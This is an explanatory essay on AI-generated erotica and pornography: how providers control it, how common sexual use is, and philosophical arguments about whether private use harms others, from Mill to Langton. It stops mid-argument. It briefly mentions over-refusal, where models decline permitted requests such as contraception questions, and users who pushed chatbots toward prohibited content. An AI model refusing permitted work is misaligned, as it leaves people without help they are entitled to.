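# Sexually explicit AI content and its disputed effects on other people

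## What AI sexual content is and whom it might affect

Generative AI systems can write sexual stories, take part in sexual role-play, and make sexual images, audio and video. Some companies let adults use their systems this way and others forbid it. Much of the argument over these rules is about whether a person's private sexual reading or viewing concerns anyone else, a question that is older than AI.

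One adult might ask an assistant such as ChatGPT for an erotic story about two invented adults. Another might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a nude image of her. Both may want the material only for themselves and never show it to anyone. But unlike the characters in the story, the colleague is a real person who has not agreed to any of this, and the image could humiliate her if it ever left the user's device.

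An external effect is a benefit or harm of one person's use that falls on someone who did not choose it. Conduct is self-regarding when it affects only the person who engages in it, or affects others only with their free consent. When a couple write erotica together with a chatbot, their conduct is self-regarding because both have agreed. The colleague's picture is not self-regarding because it is non-consensual intimate imagery, a category that covers sexual or nude images of a real person, including synthetic ones, made or shared without that person's consent. The story looks self-regarding, but that depends on facts that can't be known from the request, such as whether the reader is an adult and whether the reading changes how he treats other people. External effects can also be good. If erotica made a man easier to live with, his partner would benefit from a habit she had no part in.

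### Forms of content and kinds of provider

Erotica here means written or spoken sexual content meant to arouse, and pornography means explicit images and video. The simplest form of AI erotica is the story, a finished text in answer to one request. In roleplay, or interactive erotica, the system replies turn by turn, often as the user's partner. The border between the two is loose, because requesting stories can also be a sort of exchange, even if no character addresses the reader. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied people who used ChatGPT to generate fiction of all kinds and found that they often sent nearly the same prompt again to get another version. Among users with at least two conversations, the average rate of such repetition was 42 percent.

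Voice makes the same material more like a phone call. Images and video raise a different problem because a user can start from a photograph of a real person, as users of xAI's chatbot Grok did around the start of 2026. Text can also describe a real person, but readers won't mistake it for a photograph.

The providers of this content also vary. People mostly use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for other things, so their developers need rules that suit novelists, office workers and people looking for arousal. Companion apps sell a relationship with an AI character. Replika gives each user a single customisable partner, while Character.AI lets users write characters and share them with others. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) report that Character.AI has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. They read 2,468 character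 descriptions and found that many set up romantic or intimate roleplay, a good number of them with violence or unequal power. The descriptions record what their creators wanted, which may differ from what the characters did in conversation. They also examined 2,078 Reddit posts, in which some users complained of too much sexual content and others of too little.

The distinction between AI assistants and companions has become less clear. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, discussed both OpenAI's plan to offer erotica to verified adults and xAI's "companion mode", which added a highly sexualised anime character called Ani to Grok.

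Dedicated generators produce only sexual content. Gupta and colleagues name RedQuill and My Spicy Vanilla, which turn a user's typed fantasy into a story and advertise themselves as private and unfiltered. They also note that commercial pornography sites now run image and video models. Such services often use smaller, customised models.

Finally, a user can use an open-weight model without a service, because its developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model at home, and no company sees the request.

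### Four layers of control

A provider can permit or block sexual content at four points, and each has its own blind spots.

Developers can limit sexual content as early as the choice of training data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A developer can remove sexual writing from that text, or nude pictures from an image model's data, so that the finished model has little sexual material to draw on. This restricts all users equally, whatever their age or purpose, and a careless filter also removes medical writing, sex education and a fair amount of literature.

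In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model what counts as a good response and when to refuse. Chatterji and colleagues note that this stage typically includes constraints against harmful classes of response. The model can then take context into account and write a love scene while declining something cruder. It can also mistakenly decline a request that its own rules permit, such as a question about contraception. This error is called over-refusal.

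Classifiers are programs outside the model that sort requests or outputs into categories, such as permitted and forbidden, so that the provider can block the forbidden ones. They range from word lists to large models. Character.AI applies a basic keyword filter when users create characters, but Kieserman and colleagues found it inconsistent. At least one character with a flagrantly unacceptable description had passed the filter, and it was still there months after they reported it. New forms of content need new classifiers. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, received a steady flow of sexual messages. Once users could send it pictures, explicit photographs followed, and the analysts needed special training and new detection models.

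Gupta and two colleagues labelled 300 conversations by hand and agreed well but imperfectly on which were sexually explicit, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. They then used a language model as a classifier. It was right about 84 percent of the conversations it marked as explicit, but it missed about three in ten of those the researchers had marked. The classifier was a research tool, not a company's safeguard, but the same ambiguity affects deployed systems.

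The last layer is warning users and suspending or banning their accounts. This can address a pattern that is visible over weeks of use but not in any single request. It works only where users have accounts, and a banned user can often open another.

The two requests from the beginning require different things from these layers. For the story, a provider that permits erotica mostly needs to know that the reader is an adult, which is a fact about the account. For the picture of the colleague, a classifier that inspects only outputs could miss that she is a real person, because the evidence is in the uploaded photograph and the finished picture may look just like one of someone who does not exist. When a user runs an open-weight model at home, the developer can influence what it produces only through the training it has already done, and other people can undo some of that by training the model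 further.

### How common sexual use is

Nobody has a count of sexually explicit AI content across all services. Published shares range from under 0.1 percent to 10 percent, mostly because researchers counted different things in different places.

OpenAI's figures cover the largest population. Chatterji and colleagues, several of them OpenAI staff, drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a model sort the messages into 24 categories. None of the categories is sexual, and the nearest are Relationships and Personal Reflection, at 1.9 percent of messages, and Games and Role Play, at 0.4 percent, whose sample prompts include a request that ChatGPT act as the user's AI girlfriend. Neither share measures sexual use, because most roleplay is presumably nonsexual and an erotic story would most naturally fall under Write Fiction. Still, ChatGPT's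 consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 0.4 percent of that is about ten million messages a day.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that romantic and sexual roleplay together made up less than 0.1 percent of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. The sample was 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Anthropic defined sexual roleplay narrowly, requiring detailed descriptions of sexual acts or fantasies, and counted roleplay of any kind only if the user had sent at least four messages. It also excluded all conversations whose main purpose was to create content, such as non-interactive fiction, so the figure would not include the erotic story about two invented adults.

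The highest share comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered the first release between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering users free access in return for consent to publish the logs. Gupta and colleagues classed 57,724 of its 573,453 English conversations, or 10 percent, as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of those were fiction, including roleplay. Their classifier missed more explicit conversations than it wrongly included, so the true share may be nearer 12 percent, but this is a rough estimate based on 300 hand-labelled conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *WildChat* that OpenAI's own moderation classifier marked a smaller share of the same collection as sexual, 5.93 percent, compared with 0.08 percent or less in each of four other public datasets.

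WildChat's users were unusual. They needed no account, paid nothing and found the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with machine learning. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some came specifically to push the models toward prohibited content. Two percent of the people who used the chatbots for fiction produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. The same proportional drop would reduce the sexually explicit share from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

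Sexual use is probably most common on companion apps, but public logs are lacking, so researchers have studied what users write about the apps. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examines Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and finds that sexual or erotic roleplay was the main topic of less than 8 percent of posts about relationships with the bots. Companionship and romance were each the main topic of roughly six times as many. This suggests that people in these communities do not talk mostly about sex, but it is weak evidence of how they use the bots. Each post was assigned a single topic, so a post about companionship that also described erotic roleplay counted as companionship. Users may also prefer not to discuss sex with strangers. When Replika removed its erotic features, many users felt a real loss, and the company reversed course.

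Reports of overwhelming demand are less well supported. Nolan cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy was the most common use. Chatterji and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study as a hand-labelled collection of Reddit threads, Quora answers and online articles, and they think it is unrepresentative. Use for companionship and therapy is also not a measure of demand for sexual content.

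A ban on sexual content lowers its measured share of use in several ways. People who want erotica learn that an assistant refuses and go to a service that does not. Those who try anyway may give up after a message or two, and Anthropic's four-message rule then excludes the attempt from the count. OpenAI's sample left out banned accounts and deleted conversations, and people probably delete sexual conversations more often than others. Anthropic says that its figure reflects Claude's training to discourage such roleplay, and it warns that platforms built for the purpose may look very different. The WildChat figure was less affected by refusals because it counts requests, including those that the model turned down.

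The Claude figure mostly reflects the demand that remains after a ban, and the WildChat figure reflects the habits of a small and unusually keen group. A mainstream assistant that openly allowed erotica would probably see a share somewhere between the two, but neither study shows where. The share matters less for effects on other people than it first seems to, because even one sexual image of a colleague has a victim, whereas a thousand private stories may affect only their readers.

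### Other people who might be affected

- Real people whose likeness a user puts into sexual material without their consent.
- Children, whom synthetic abuse material may depict or endanger.
- Minors who gain access to content meant for adults.
- People whom a user treats worse, or attacks, because of attitudes that the material fed.
- Partners, relatives and friends, if attachment to an interactive system draws the user away from them.
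- Victims of other prohibited content, if permitting erotica makes the remaining bans harder to enforce.
- People who object to others having such material at all, if their objection counts as a harm.

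## The argument that private erotica concerns only its user

The usual defence of private erotica comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may compel a person against his will for one purpose only, to prevent harm to others. In whatever merely concerns himself, his independence is absolute. For someone who asks a chatbot for an erotic story, the argument runs like this:

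1. The user is an adult.
2. He consents. He asked for the material, and nobody forced or deceived him.
3. He uses it in private.
4. His use damages no one else's rights or interests.
5. Society may interfere with an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others.

Therefore society may not stop him.

Mill admitted that self-regarding conduct can affect others, since a person who damages himself may distress his family and cost them money. He thought society should intervene only when the person breaks a definite duty to someone, and should then punish the breach, whatever led to it. His example was George Barnwell, a character in an old play who murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress. The court would have hanged him just the same if he had wanted the money to set up in business. On this view, a father who neglects his children because he spends every evening in erotic roleplay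 wrongs them by the neglect, as much as he would if he spent those evenings playing chess.

This argument does not depend on whether erotica is good for the reader. In *On Liberty*, Mill accepted that a person will make mistakes despite advice and warnings, but he thought it a far greater evil to let others constrain him for what they believe is his own good.

Critics of AI erotica attack different premises. Those who worry about minors doubt premise 1, or doubt that a provider can tell whether it is true. Those who believe that companion apps exploit lonely people question premise 2, because they doubt that the user's consent is worth much. Premise 3 fails when the material is displayed in public. Premise 4 attracts the most objections, because every claim of injury to someone else contradicts it, whether the injury is from fake pictures of real people, sexual violence or the neglect of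 a partner. Some feminists also reject premise 4, arguing that erotica lowers the status of women even when no performer took part. The worry about enforcement spillover is another objection to premise 4, but it concerns the developer's conduct. If permitting erotica weakens a developer's other bans, the harm comes from the developer's permission, and the user's own reading may be innocent.

Privacy supports the argument less than it appears to. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a man who buys a remote ranch so that he can torture his own animals every evening without disturbing anybody. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973), Feinberg thought the most inviting answer was to extend the idea of harm to include the animals. The ranch's remoteness spares the neighbours the noise but does not protect the animals. The same reasoning applies to a nude picture of a colleague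 that never leaves the user's device.

### Harm and offence

Premise 4 depends on what "harm" means. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set out the difficulty in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), a response to the Williams Committee's 1979 report to the British government on obscenity law. If harm means only damage to someone's body, property or finances, premise 5 would rule out many ordinary laws, such as limits on the private use of the seashore. If it also includes distress and annoyance, nearly everything harms somebody, so premise 5 protects almost nothing.

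Feinberg's solution was to treat offence separately from harm. A person suffers harm when someone wrongfully sets back his interests, for example by injuring him or ruining his reputation. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or embarrassment. Such states have little in common except that they don't hurt and that everyone dislikes them, according to the definition reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023). In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), Feinberg accepted that preventing shock or disgust is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition. Other reasons can outweigh it, and he gave tests for when they should.

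Feinberg took the tests from nuisance law, where a court weighs a neighbour's discomfort against the value of whatever causes it. He weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. The seriousness depends on how intense the offence is, how long it lasts and how widely people would feel it. It counts for less if they could easily avoid it, and for less still if they chose to expose themselves to it. The reasonableness depends on how much the conduct matters to the person, its value to others, whether he could do it somewhere else, and whether he is acting out of spite. To test readers' intuitions, Feinberg described a bus ride on which other passengers do a series of revolting or sexual things in front of someone who can't conveniently get off.

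By these tests, someone silently reading an erotic conversation on his phone causes little offence, even on that bus. If he plays it aloud in voice mode, the offence becomes serious, but he could easily use headphones instead.

That leaves the offence people take at merely knowing that others do such things. In his 1973 essay Feinberg was reluctant to accept any principle of offence, because prejudice can make people feel disgust at innocent activities. He accepted one because of cases like a lurid sexual billboard in Times Square, which probably injures nobody but which even a dedicated liberal would hesitate to defend. He required at least that the material be likely to offend almost everybody, not just a shifting majority. His later book gave more room to "profound" offence, such as people feel at the mistreatment of a corpse they will never see, and he admitted that the law of nuisance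 is a poor model for it. Even so, he generally held that offence at bare knowledge could not justify a criminal ban, because the person who is upset has not been wronged.

### Whether a society may enforce its morality

In 1957 the Wolfenden Committee recommended that British law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private, because some private morality is not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, disagreed, and his dispute with the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart became the standard debate on whether the law should enforce private morality.

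Devlin thought that a community cannot exist without shared moral convictions, which he described as invisible bonds. He concluded that society may protect its moral code by law, as it protects its political institutions, and that it can no more exempt private immorality from the law than private subversion. Feinberg read this as an application of the harm principle, with society itself as the victim. On that reading, Devlin could have accepted premise 5 of Mill's argument and denied premise 4.

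Hart agreed that a society probably needs some shared morality, but he denied that it must keep its current one or that a change in its morals destroys it. Devlin replied that the code may change even while the law protects it, because reformers who are willing to go to prison prove their sincerity, and in a democracy the law will tend to give way to them. Feinberg found this argument remarkable and uncomfortably close to an old case for persecuting religious innovators, which held that true doctrine will survive persecution. He also thought that the comparison with subversion fails. We know what an illegitimate change to a constitution would be because a constitution contains rules for changing it, whereas morality has no such rules. If it has anything like them, the legitimate methods are surely argument and example, not force.

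Hart's argument seems stronger. English society did not collapse after the ban on private homosexual acts was repealed in 1967, although a defender of Devlin could answer that its shared morality changed and that the change was a loss. Anyone using Devlin's argument against AI erotica would need evidence that private use weakens some bond that people depend on.

A purer moralist needs no such evidence, because he thinks harmless wrongdoing is worth preventing for its own sake. He rejects premise 5 outright. Feinberg replied, in part, that to deter what people do alone in their rooms, the authorities would have to be able to look into every locked room in the country, and they would gain only outward conformity. But a fantasy typed into a hosted chatbot passes through a company's computers, where a classifier may already be sorting it, so enforcement there requires surveillance but not entry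 into the user's home. Feinberg's objection keeps its full force only for a model that runs on the user's own machine.

Robert George, a conservative legal philosopher, raises a different worry in *Private Acts, Public Interests*, on the site Contemporary Thinkers. He argues that one person's recreational drug use may hardly affect the public, but an epidemic of drug use does great damage, even though every act in it is private. He thinks much the same is true of pornography. He is right that private acts can add up to public harm, and Mill's principle can accommodate this, because a harm that ten million people cause together is still a harm to others. But George assumes, rather than shows, that widespread pornography use does comparable damage. The damage from drug epidemics is visible in hospitals and courts. If the damage from pornography is to a culture's moral tone, his argument raises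 the same dispute as Devlin's.

Dworkin took the cultural version more seriously than most liberals do. He conceded that a right to use pornography in private limits a majority's power to shape its surroundings, including the sexual culture in which it raises its children. He also thought the usual defences of free speech fit pornography badly, since hardly anyone believes that a community is better off with more of it. Toscano (2022), in *Pornografía, odio y libertad de expresión*, likewise treats pornography and hate speech as cases that force defenders of free speech to re-examine their traditional arguments.

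### Whether disapproval counts as an effect

Suppose a man's reading harms nobody, but his neighbours would very much prefer that he didn't do it. Does failing to get what they wanted count as an effect on them?

Hart argued in 1963 that such distress cannot be a ground for punishment, because punishing someone for causing it would amount to punishing him simply because others object. People would then be free to do only the things to which nobody seriously objects. Dworkin agreed with Hart's conclusion but thought this reasoning was mistaken. One can weigh the neighbours' distress against the reader's interests without giving each neighbour a veto, and if only a few are upset, the reader's interests will still outweigh their distress. Whether the distress should be weighed at all needs further argument.

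The economist Amartya Sen showed how deep the problem goes. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with a common complaint about majority rule, that it is illiberal. If a man wants pink walls in his own house, society should let him have them even if most people would rather they were white. Sen proved that liberty can conflict with something much weaker than majority rule, namely unanimity. He asked for a method of social choice that would meet three conditions:

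- It must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must prefer it too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each have some personal matter, represented by a pair of outcomes, on which their own preference decides for society.

No method can meet all three and always find a best outcome. Sen's example was D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A jury had acquitted its British publisher of obscenity ten years earlier. Sen imagined one copy and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. In outcome *a* the prude reads it, in *b* the lewd man reads it, and in *c* no one does.

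| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *c* (no one reads it) | *a* (prude reads it) | *b* (lewd man reads it) |
| Lewd man | *a* (prude reads it) | *b* (lewd man reads it) | *c* (no one reads it) |

The middle of the table is strange, but Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes an account of the two men's motives. The lewd man would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting the prude even more. The prude hates such books but would rather read this one himself because he thinks it is less dangerous in his hands.

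Society now has to rank the outcomes. Whether the prude reads the book or no one does is the prude's own affair, and he would rather not read it, so *c* beats *a*. Whether the lewd man reads it or no one does is the lewd man's affair, and he would like to read it, so *b* beats *c*. But both men prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* beats *b* by unanimity. Society therefore prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, which means that whichever outcome it picks, it prefers another.

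The same problem arises beyond the example of a single book. Suppose the choice between *w* and *x* is private to one person, who prefers *w*, and the choice between *y* and *z* is private to another, who prefers *y*. Suppose also that both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*. Liberty then requires ranking *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*, while unanimity requires ranking *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Together, these requirements again form a cycle, with *w* above *x*, *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *w*, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

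The preferences in the novel example form a cycle only because each man cares about what the other reads. An ordinary user of AI erotica doesn't want to make his disapproving neighbour read it. He ranks *b* first, where he reads his story and his neighbour reads nothing, and doesn't much care about the other outcomes. The two men then no longer agree that *a* is better than *b*, so unanimity doesn't rank one above the other, and liberty alone selects *b*. Sen's theorem shows that even a very modest respect for what people want can conflict with liberty once it includes their wishes about one another's lives, but it is not an argument for banning erotica.

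### Replies to the theorem

Allan Gibbard, in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), suggested that people can waive their rights. The prude has a right to insist on *c*, where no one reads the book, over *a*, where he reads it. But he can foresee that if he declines the book, the lewd man will exercise his own right and read it, which gives *b*, the outcome the prude likes least. The prude does better by giving up his right and reading the book himself. Without his claim, *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, so there is no cycle. The two men in the account that Crooked Timber quotes reach this agreement.

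This bargain is a strange victory for liberty, since the prude ends up with a book he hates and the lewd man goes without one he wants. Sen later objected, in *Liberty and Social Choice* (1983), that such a bargain would be hard to keep. The prude has reason to pretend to read, the lewd man has reason to find another copy, and enforcing the bargain would require watching what they do in private. A person may also prefer an outcome without being willing to trade his rights for it. But the idea of waiver explains how disapproval can properly influence private conduct. A woman who dislikes her partner's use of erotic chatbots can ask him to stop, and he may agree to give it up because she matters more to him. The millions of strangers who dislike it have no such agreement with him.

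Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, denied that rights belong in a social ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he proposed that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that any social choice is made among the options that remain. The prude decides not to read, the lewd man decides to read, and *b* results. No contradiction arises, because society never ranks *b* against *a*.

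This fits ordinary legal practice well, since Parliament doesn't rank the possible readers of a novel. But the conflict remains, because both men would still prefer *a* to the outcome of exercising their rights, much as two prisoners who each act sensibly can end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nozick in effect accepts this drawback, and I think a defender of private liberty should too.

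Sen's own proposal, in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), was to reconsider whether every preference should count. A person can have a wish and also believe that society should ignore it. The lewd man may want the prude to read Lawrence and still admit that the prude's reading is none of his business. If he asks society to ignore that wish, the unanimous preference for *a* over *b* no longer counts, and *b* wins. Sen proved that one such person is enough to avoid the contradiction. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on somebody's good will, and the cycle comes back if nobody respects other people's rights in this way.

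### Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences

An external preference is a preference about what other people do or have, rather than about one's own life. Dworkin argued that a government should disregard external preferences, whether or not the people who hold them agree. He was criticizing a common form of utilitarianism, which holds that the best policy is the one that satisfies the most preferences, weighted by their strength.

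Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban on private erotica would deprive one user of 10 units of satisfaction, and that each of 1,000 neighbours would gain 0.05 units from knowing that he had to stop. If all satisfaction counts, the ban produces a total gain of 50 units against a loss of 10. Unlike Sen's cycle, this result can arise even if the user has no preferences about his neighbours' private conduct, provided there are enough neighbours.

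Dworkin thought that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, giving everybody's preferences the same weight. But a great many people might adore a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the government satisfies this wish along with all the others, Sarah gets more than her share, just as if the constitution had openly favoured her. Similarly, a Nazi might want Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian can't treat this as just another preference to satisfy, because utilitarianism implies that the Nazi is wrong about what people are owed.

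The neighbours' disapproval is less vicious, but Dworkin thought it works in the same way, because the user would lose on the grounds that others find his idea of a good sexual life degrading. Dworkin therefore defended a right to moral independence, under which nobody should suffer a disadvantage, including a loss of liberty, just because officials or fellow citizens think his way of life ignoble. Without the external preferences, the count in the invented example is 10 to 0.

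This right still lets a government act against ordinary harms. If private use of pornography significantly increased violent crime, Dworkin would have let the government restrict it, as it might restrict Shakespeare or the Bible if they had the same effect. The right also permits some control of public display, though he found the motives for such control hard to separate. A person may dislike explicit posters on the way to the grocer because he wants sex to stay special in his own life, and also because he despises the people who enjoy them. Dworkin's compromise was to allow restrictions that do no serious damage to users. Having to travel to a special shop is not serious damage if the trip is no longer than one for stereo equipment. Some embarrassment is acceptable as a by-product, but a rule against plain brown wrappers would violate the right because its whole purpose would be to embarrass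 users. An identity check for erotic chat raises the same question, since it might be meant to keep children out or to shame adults into leaving.

Hart was not persuaded. His essay *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino (1992), in *Rights*, reprinted, describes political philosophers as moving from an old faith in utilitarianism to a new faith in basic rights, and finds the new faith brilliant but unconvincing. According to Dworkin, who reported and answered the criticisms, Hart made at least four against him:

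- Counting the wishes of Sarah's admirers does not count anyone twice, and ignoring them would undercount the admirers. Dworkin replied that preferences are not votes. An admirer who reports a wish about Sarah still has all his other wishes in the scales.
- A minority that loses the count has not been told that it is inferior, only that it is too small. Dworkin agreed that this is often so, but not when the majority wins only by counting its disgust at how the minority lives.
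- Heterosexual liberals helped to repeal the law against homosexual acts in 1967, and their preferences were external as well. Dworkin answered that they were right to campaign for what they thought just. They offered arguments, and did not claim that their own numbers made the reform just.
- If the wrong lies in unequal treatment, a tyrant who bans one kind of sex could put it right by banning every kind. Dworkin thought that such a tyrant would lack any concern for his subjects, and that we need no theory of rights to condemn him.

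The last objection is the most damaging. A ban takes away a reader's freedom to read erotica, and he loses just as much if the law stops everyone else from reading it too. Dworkin's answer covers a mad tyrant but not a well-meaning government that imposes a general ban. Yet Hart's alternative, which bases rights on important human interests, may protect erotica less well than it protects sexual relationships or religion. Dworkin thought it implausible that being denied dirty books damages any important interest.

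Dworkin's narrower point, that disapproval does not become a harm by being widespread, still holds, at least for anyone who starts from equal concern. But his argument assumes a utilitarian background theory, which he doubted was the best one, and it excludes people's kind wishes for others along with their unkind ones. It also doesn't answer objectors who can point to an injury. The colleague in the nude picture has a preference about her own body and reputation, and every version of the argument still counts that preference.

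### Whether a company's refusal is coercion

Mill's argument concerns the power that society can legitimately exercise over a person against his will, and he feared the pressure of public opinion as much as the law. A private AI company that declines to write erotica is a different case from either, because it is not obviously doing anything to the person who wants it.

Mill thought people should be free to act on their dislikes, within limits. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that depraved taste properly makes a person an object of distaste, or in extreme cases contempt, but does not justify harming him. He added that we need not seek such a person's company, because avoiding him exercises our own individuality without suppressing his. By the same reasoning, a ghostwriter may turn down an erotic novel, and a company may decline to offer AI erotica if its staff would rather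 build something else.

Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats, which make someone worse off than he would be in the normal or morally expected course of events, from offers, which do not. When a company's model refuses to write an erotic story, the user is about as well off as he would have been if the company had never existed. He can still try a dedicated generator or run an open-weight model at home.

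The comparison is weaker when the company does more than decline. If it closes a user's account over one story, and he loses years of unrelated work stored there, it has imposed something much more like a penalty. The number of firms that refuse also matters. If every major developer, app store and payment company refused the same lawful material, an adult would be in much the same position as under a ban, and Mill's fear of social pressure would apply even if no official had ordered the refusals. If an official had privately ordered them, the state would be coercing him through the companies.

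The user's liberty does not automatically extend to the supplier either. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asked whether a society that must tolerate gambling and fornication must also tolerate people who make a business of them. He thought it seemed inconsistent to punish someone for helping with permissible conduct, but he also saw that the keeper of a gambling house has an interest in encouraging customers to gamble more than they would otherwise want to. He declined to decide whether the law may punish the procurer but not the client. A company whose companion app earns more the longer users stay in an erotic conversation has the same kind of interest as the gambling-house keeper.

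A general-purpose AI developer may refuse to produce erotica without showing that it harms anyone, just as a bookshop owner may decline to stock a novel they find tasteless. But if the developer says it refuses in order to protect other people, it is making a factual claim. Its freedom to refuse is not evidence for that claim, and neither is the number of people who approve.

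## Whether content made without performers can still harm

Some of the most serious complaints against the pornographic film industry are about how it treats performers. Some producers have forced or tricked people into performing, or injured them during filming. An AI story about two invented adults has no performers, so making it can't harm anyone in these ways.

Indianapolis tried to address harm to performers, and to women in general, in a 1984 ordinance that treated pornography as sex discrimination. It allowed complaints about coerced performances, even if the producer could show that the woman had signed a contract, accepted payment or faced no physical force. A federal appeals court struck the ordinance down in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut*. Judge Frank Easterbrook (1985) agreed that a state may punish fraud, trickery or force in the making of any film, but he observed that injuries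 to models have nothing to do with written material. He added that an image of pain need not involve pain, since nobody thinks that the actress whose character dies in the thriller *Body Double* was hurt. This point applies even more clearly to a synthetic image, which is made without an actress.

Synthetic material might do some good if people watch it instead of coerced performances, but it can still affect performers who had no part in making it.

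### Performers' work and income

Image generators learn how bodies look and move from pictures of real people. An article in MIT Technology Review explains that these include porn performers, usually not in a form that anyone could identify, and that the generators could then take business from the same performers. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a related loss. Someone who makes a fake nude of a sex worker gets what she sells without paying her, using a tool built on other sex workers' labour. (Such a picture also raises the problems of any sexual image of an identifiable person.)

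Performers have few defences. Salon's *Sex workers are fighting to own their likenesses in an AI world* (2026) reports that some now check their contracts two or three times for clauses that would sign away their likeness. It quotes law professor Lauren Diaz, who thinks copyright alone does not fully protect them against digital replicas. According to nss magazine, which cites *The Economist*, more performers are asking for clauses that forbid using their work to train AI. But such a clause binds only the other party to the contract, not a stranger who copies the finished video from a website. Most developers don't publish what is in their training sets, so nobody can count the performers affected.

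The figures on income are better, but they show little about AI. *What's the average porn creator's salary* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm SWR Data in which creators earned an average of about $58,700 a year from adult work. A 2024 calculation from OnlyFans's numbers gave only $1,300 per creator, probably because many accounts on the site earn almost nothing. SWR Data's *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income* finds that average monthly income has fallen slightly since the firm's first survey in 2022. Creators blamed age-verification laws and banking problems, among other things. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, also came out in 2022, so the timing of the decline doesn't show whether AI contributed to it.

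*Most adult creators use AI in their work, new data says* (2024) describes SWR's survey of more than 400 adult creators in the summer of 2024. Of those surveyed, 62 percent used AI tools, mostly to find ideas for content, but only 8 percent had made an interactive AI version of themselves. They were split on AI, which 36 percent saw as positive and 37 percent as negative. Easterbrook-Smith, a researcher at Massey University in New Zealand, also finds disagreement in the industry over whether AI threatens it, and cites early research in which people found images less arousing when they believed AI had made them. If that holds up, human performers will keep some advantage, at least where viewers can tell the difference.

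Even if performers clearly lost income, that would not settle whether anyone had wronged them. Mill thought that people who lose in fair competition have no right to be protected from the loss, but he made an exception for rivals who win by fraud or force. On this view, a performer can't complain merely because a machine is cheaper. She has a much better complaint if its developer trained it on her videos without asking. Writers of erotic fiction are in the same position with AI-generated text. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) list both the displacement of sex workers and fair use, the American copyright exception that AI developers often invoke, among the newer debates about AI sexual content.

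### MacKinnon's claim that pornography subordinates

A different objection concerns women who take no part in making pornography. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who helped draft the Indianapolis ordinance, defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words". The definition also required a work to present women in at least one of several ways, such as enjoying pain or humiliation, or in postures of servility or display.

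MIT OpenCourseWare's *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"* points out that this definition is stipulated, so explicit material that treats women as equals falls outside it. The definition expressly includes words and does not require a performer, so an AI story can meet it as easily as a film can.

MacKinnon thought that pornography makes inequality between men and women sexually exciting, and so men learn from it what women are. They then treat women accordingly, and because men have more power, their view of women limits what women can be. She saw pornography as part of how male dominance works, rather than as a set of opinions about women that a reader could weigh and reject, and she claimed that it *is* subordination as well as a cause of it.

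Many readers have found that last claim confused. A picture can show a woman being subordinated, and might cause men to subordinate women, but it is hard to see how the picture itself could be an act of subordination.

### Langton's speech acts

In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton used J. L. Austin's work to try to make sense of MacKinnon's claim. Austin noticed that people do several things at once when they speak. When a tennis umpire calls "Fault!", she utters a word with a certain meaning (a locutionary act), rules the serve out (an illocutionary act), and may infuriate the player as a result (a perlocutionary act). A spectator who shouts the same word may also infuriate the player, but he can't rule the serve out because he has no authority.

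Langton's argument about subordination goes roughly as follows:

1. Some illocutionary acts rank people or determine what others may do to them. When a legislator under apartheid declared that black people could not vote, his words made it so.
2. Such an act subordinates people if it unfairly ranks them as inferior, deprives them of powers, or makes discrimination against them legitimate.
3. It works only if the speaker has authority in the relevant area.
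4. Some pornography ranks women as sexual objects and presents sexual violence against them as legitimate.
5. Its makers have authority about sex for an important part of their audience, especially men who learn about sex from it.

If all this is true, this kind of pornography itself subordinates women, as the legislator's declaration subordinated black voters, and does not just cause other people to subordinate them.

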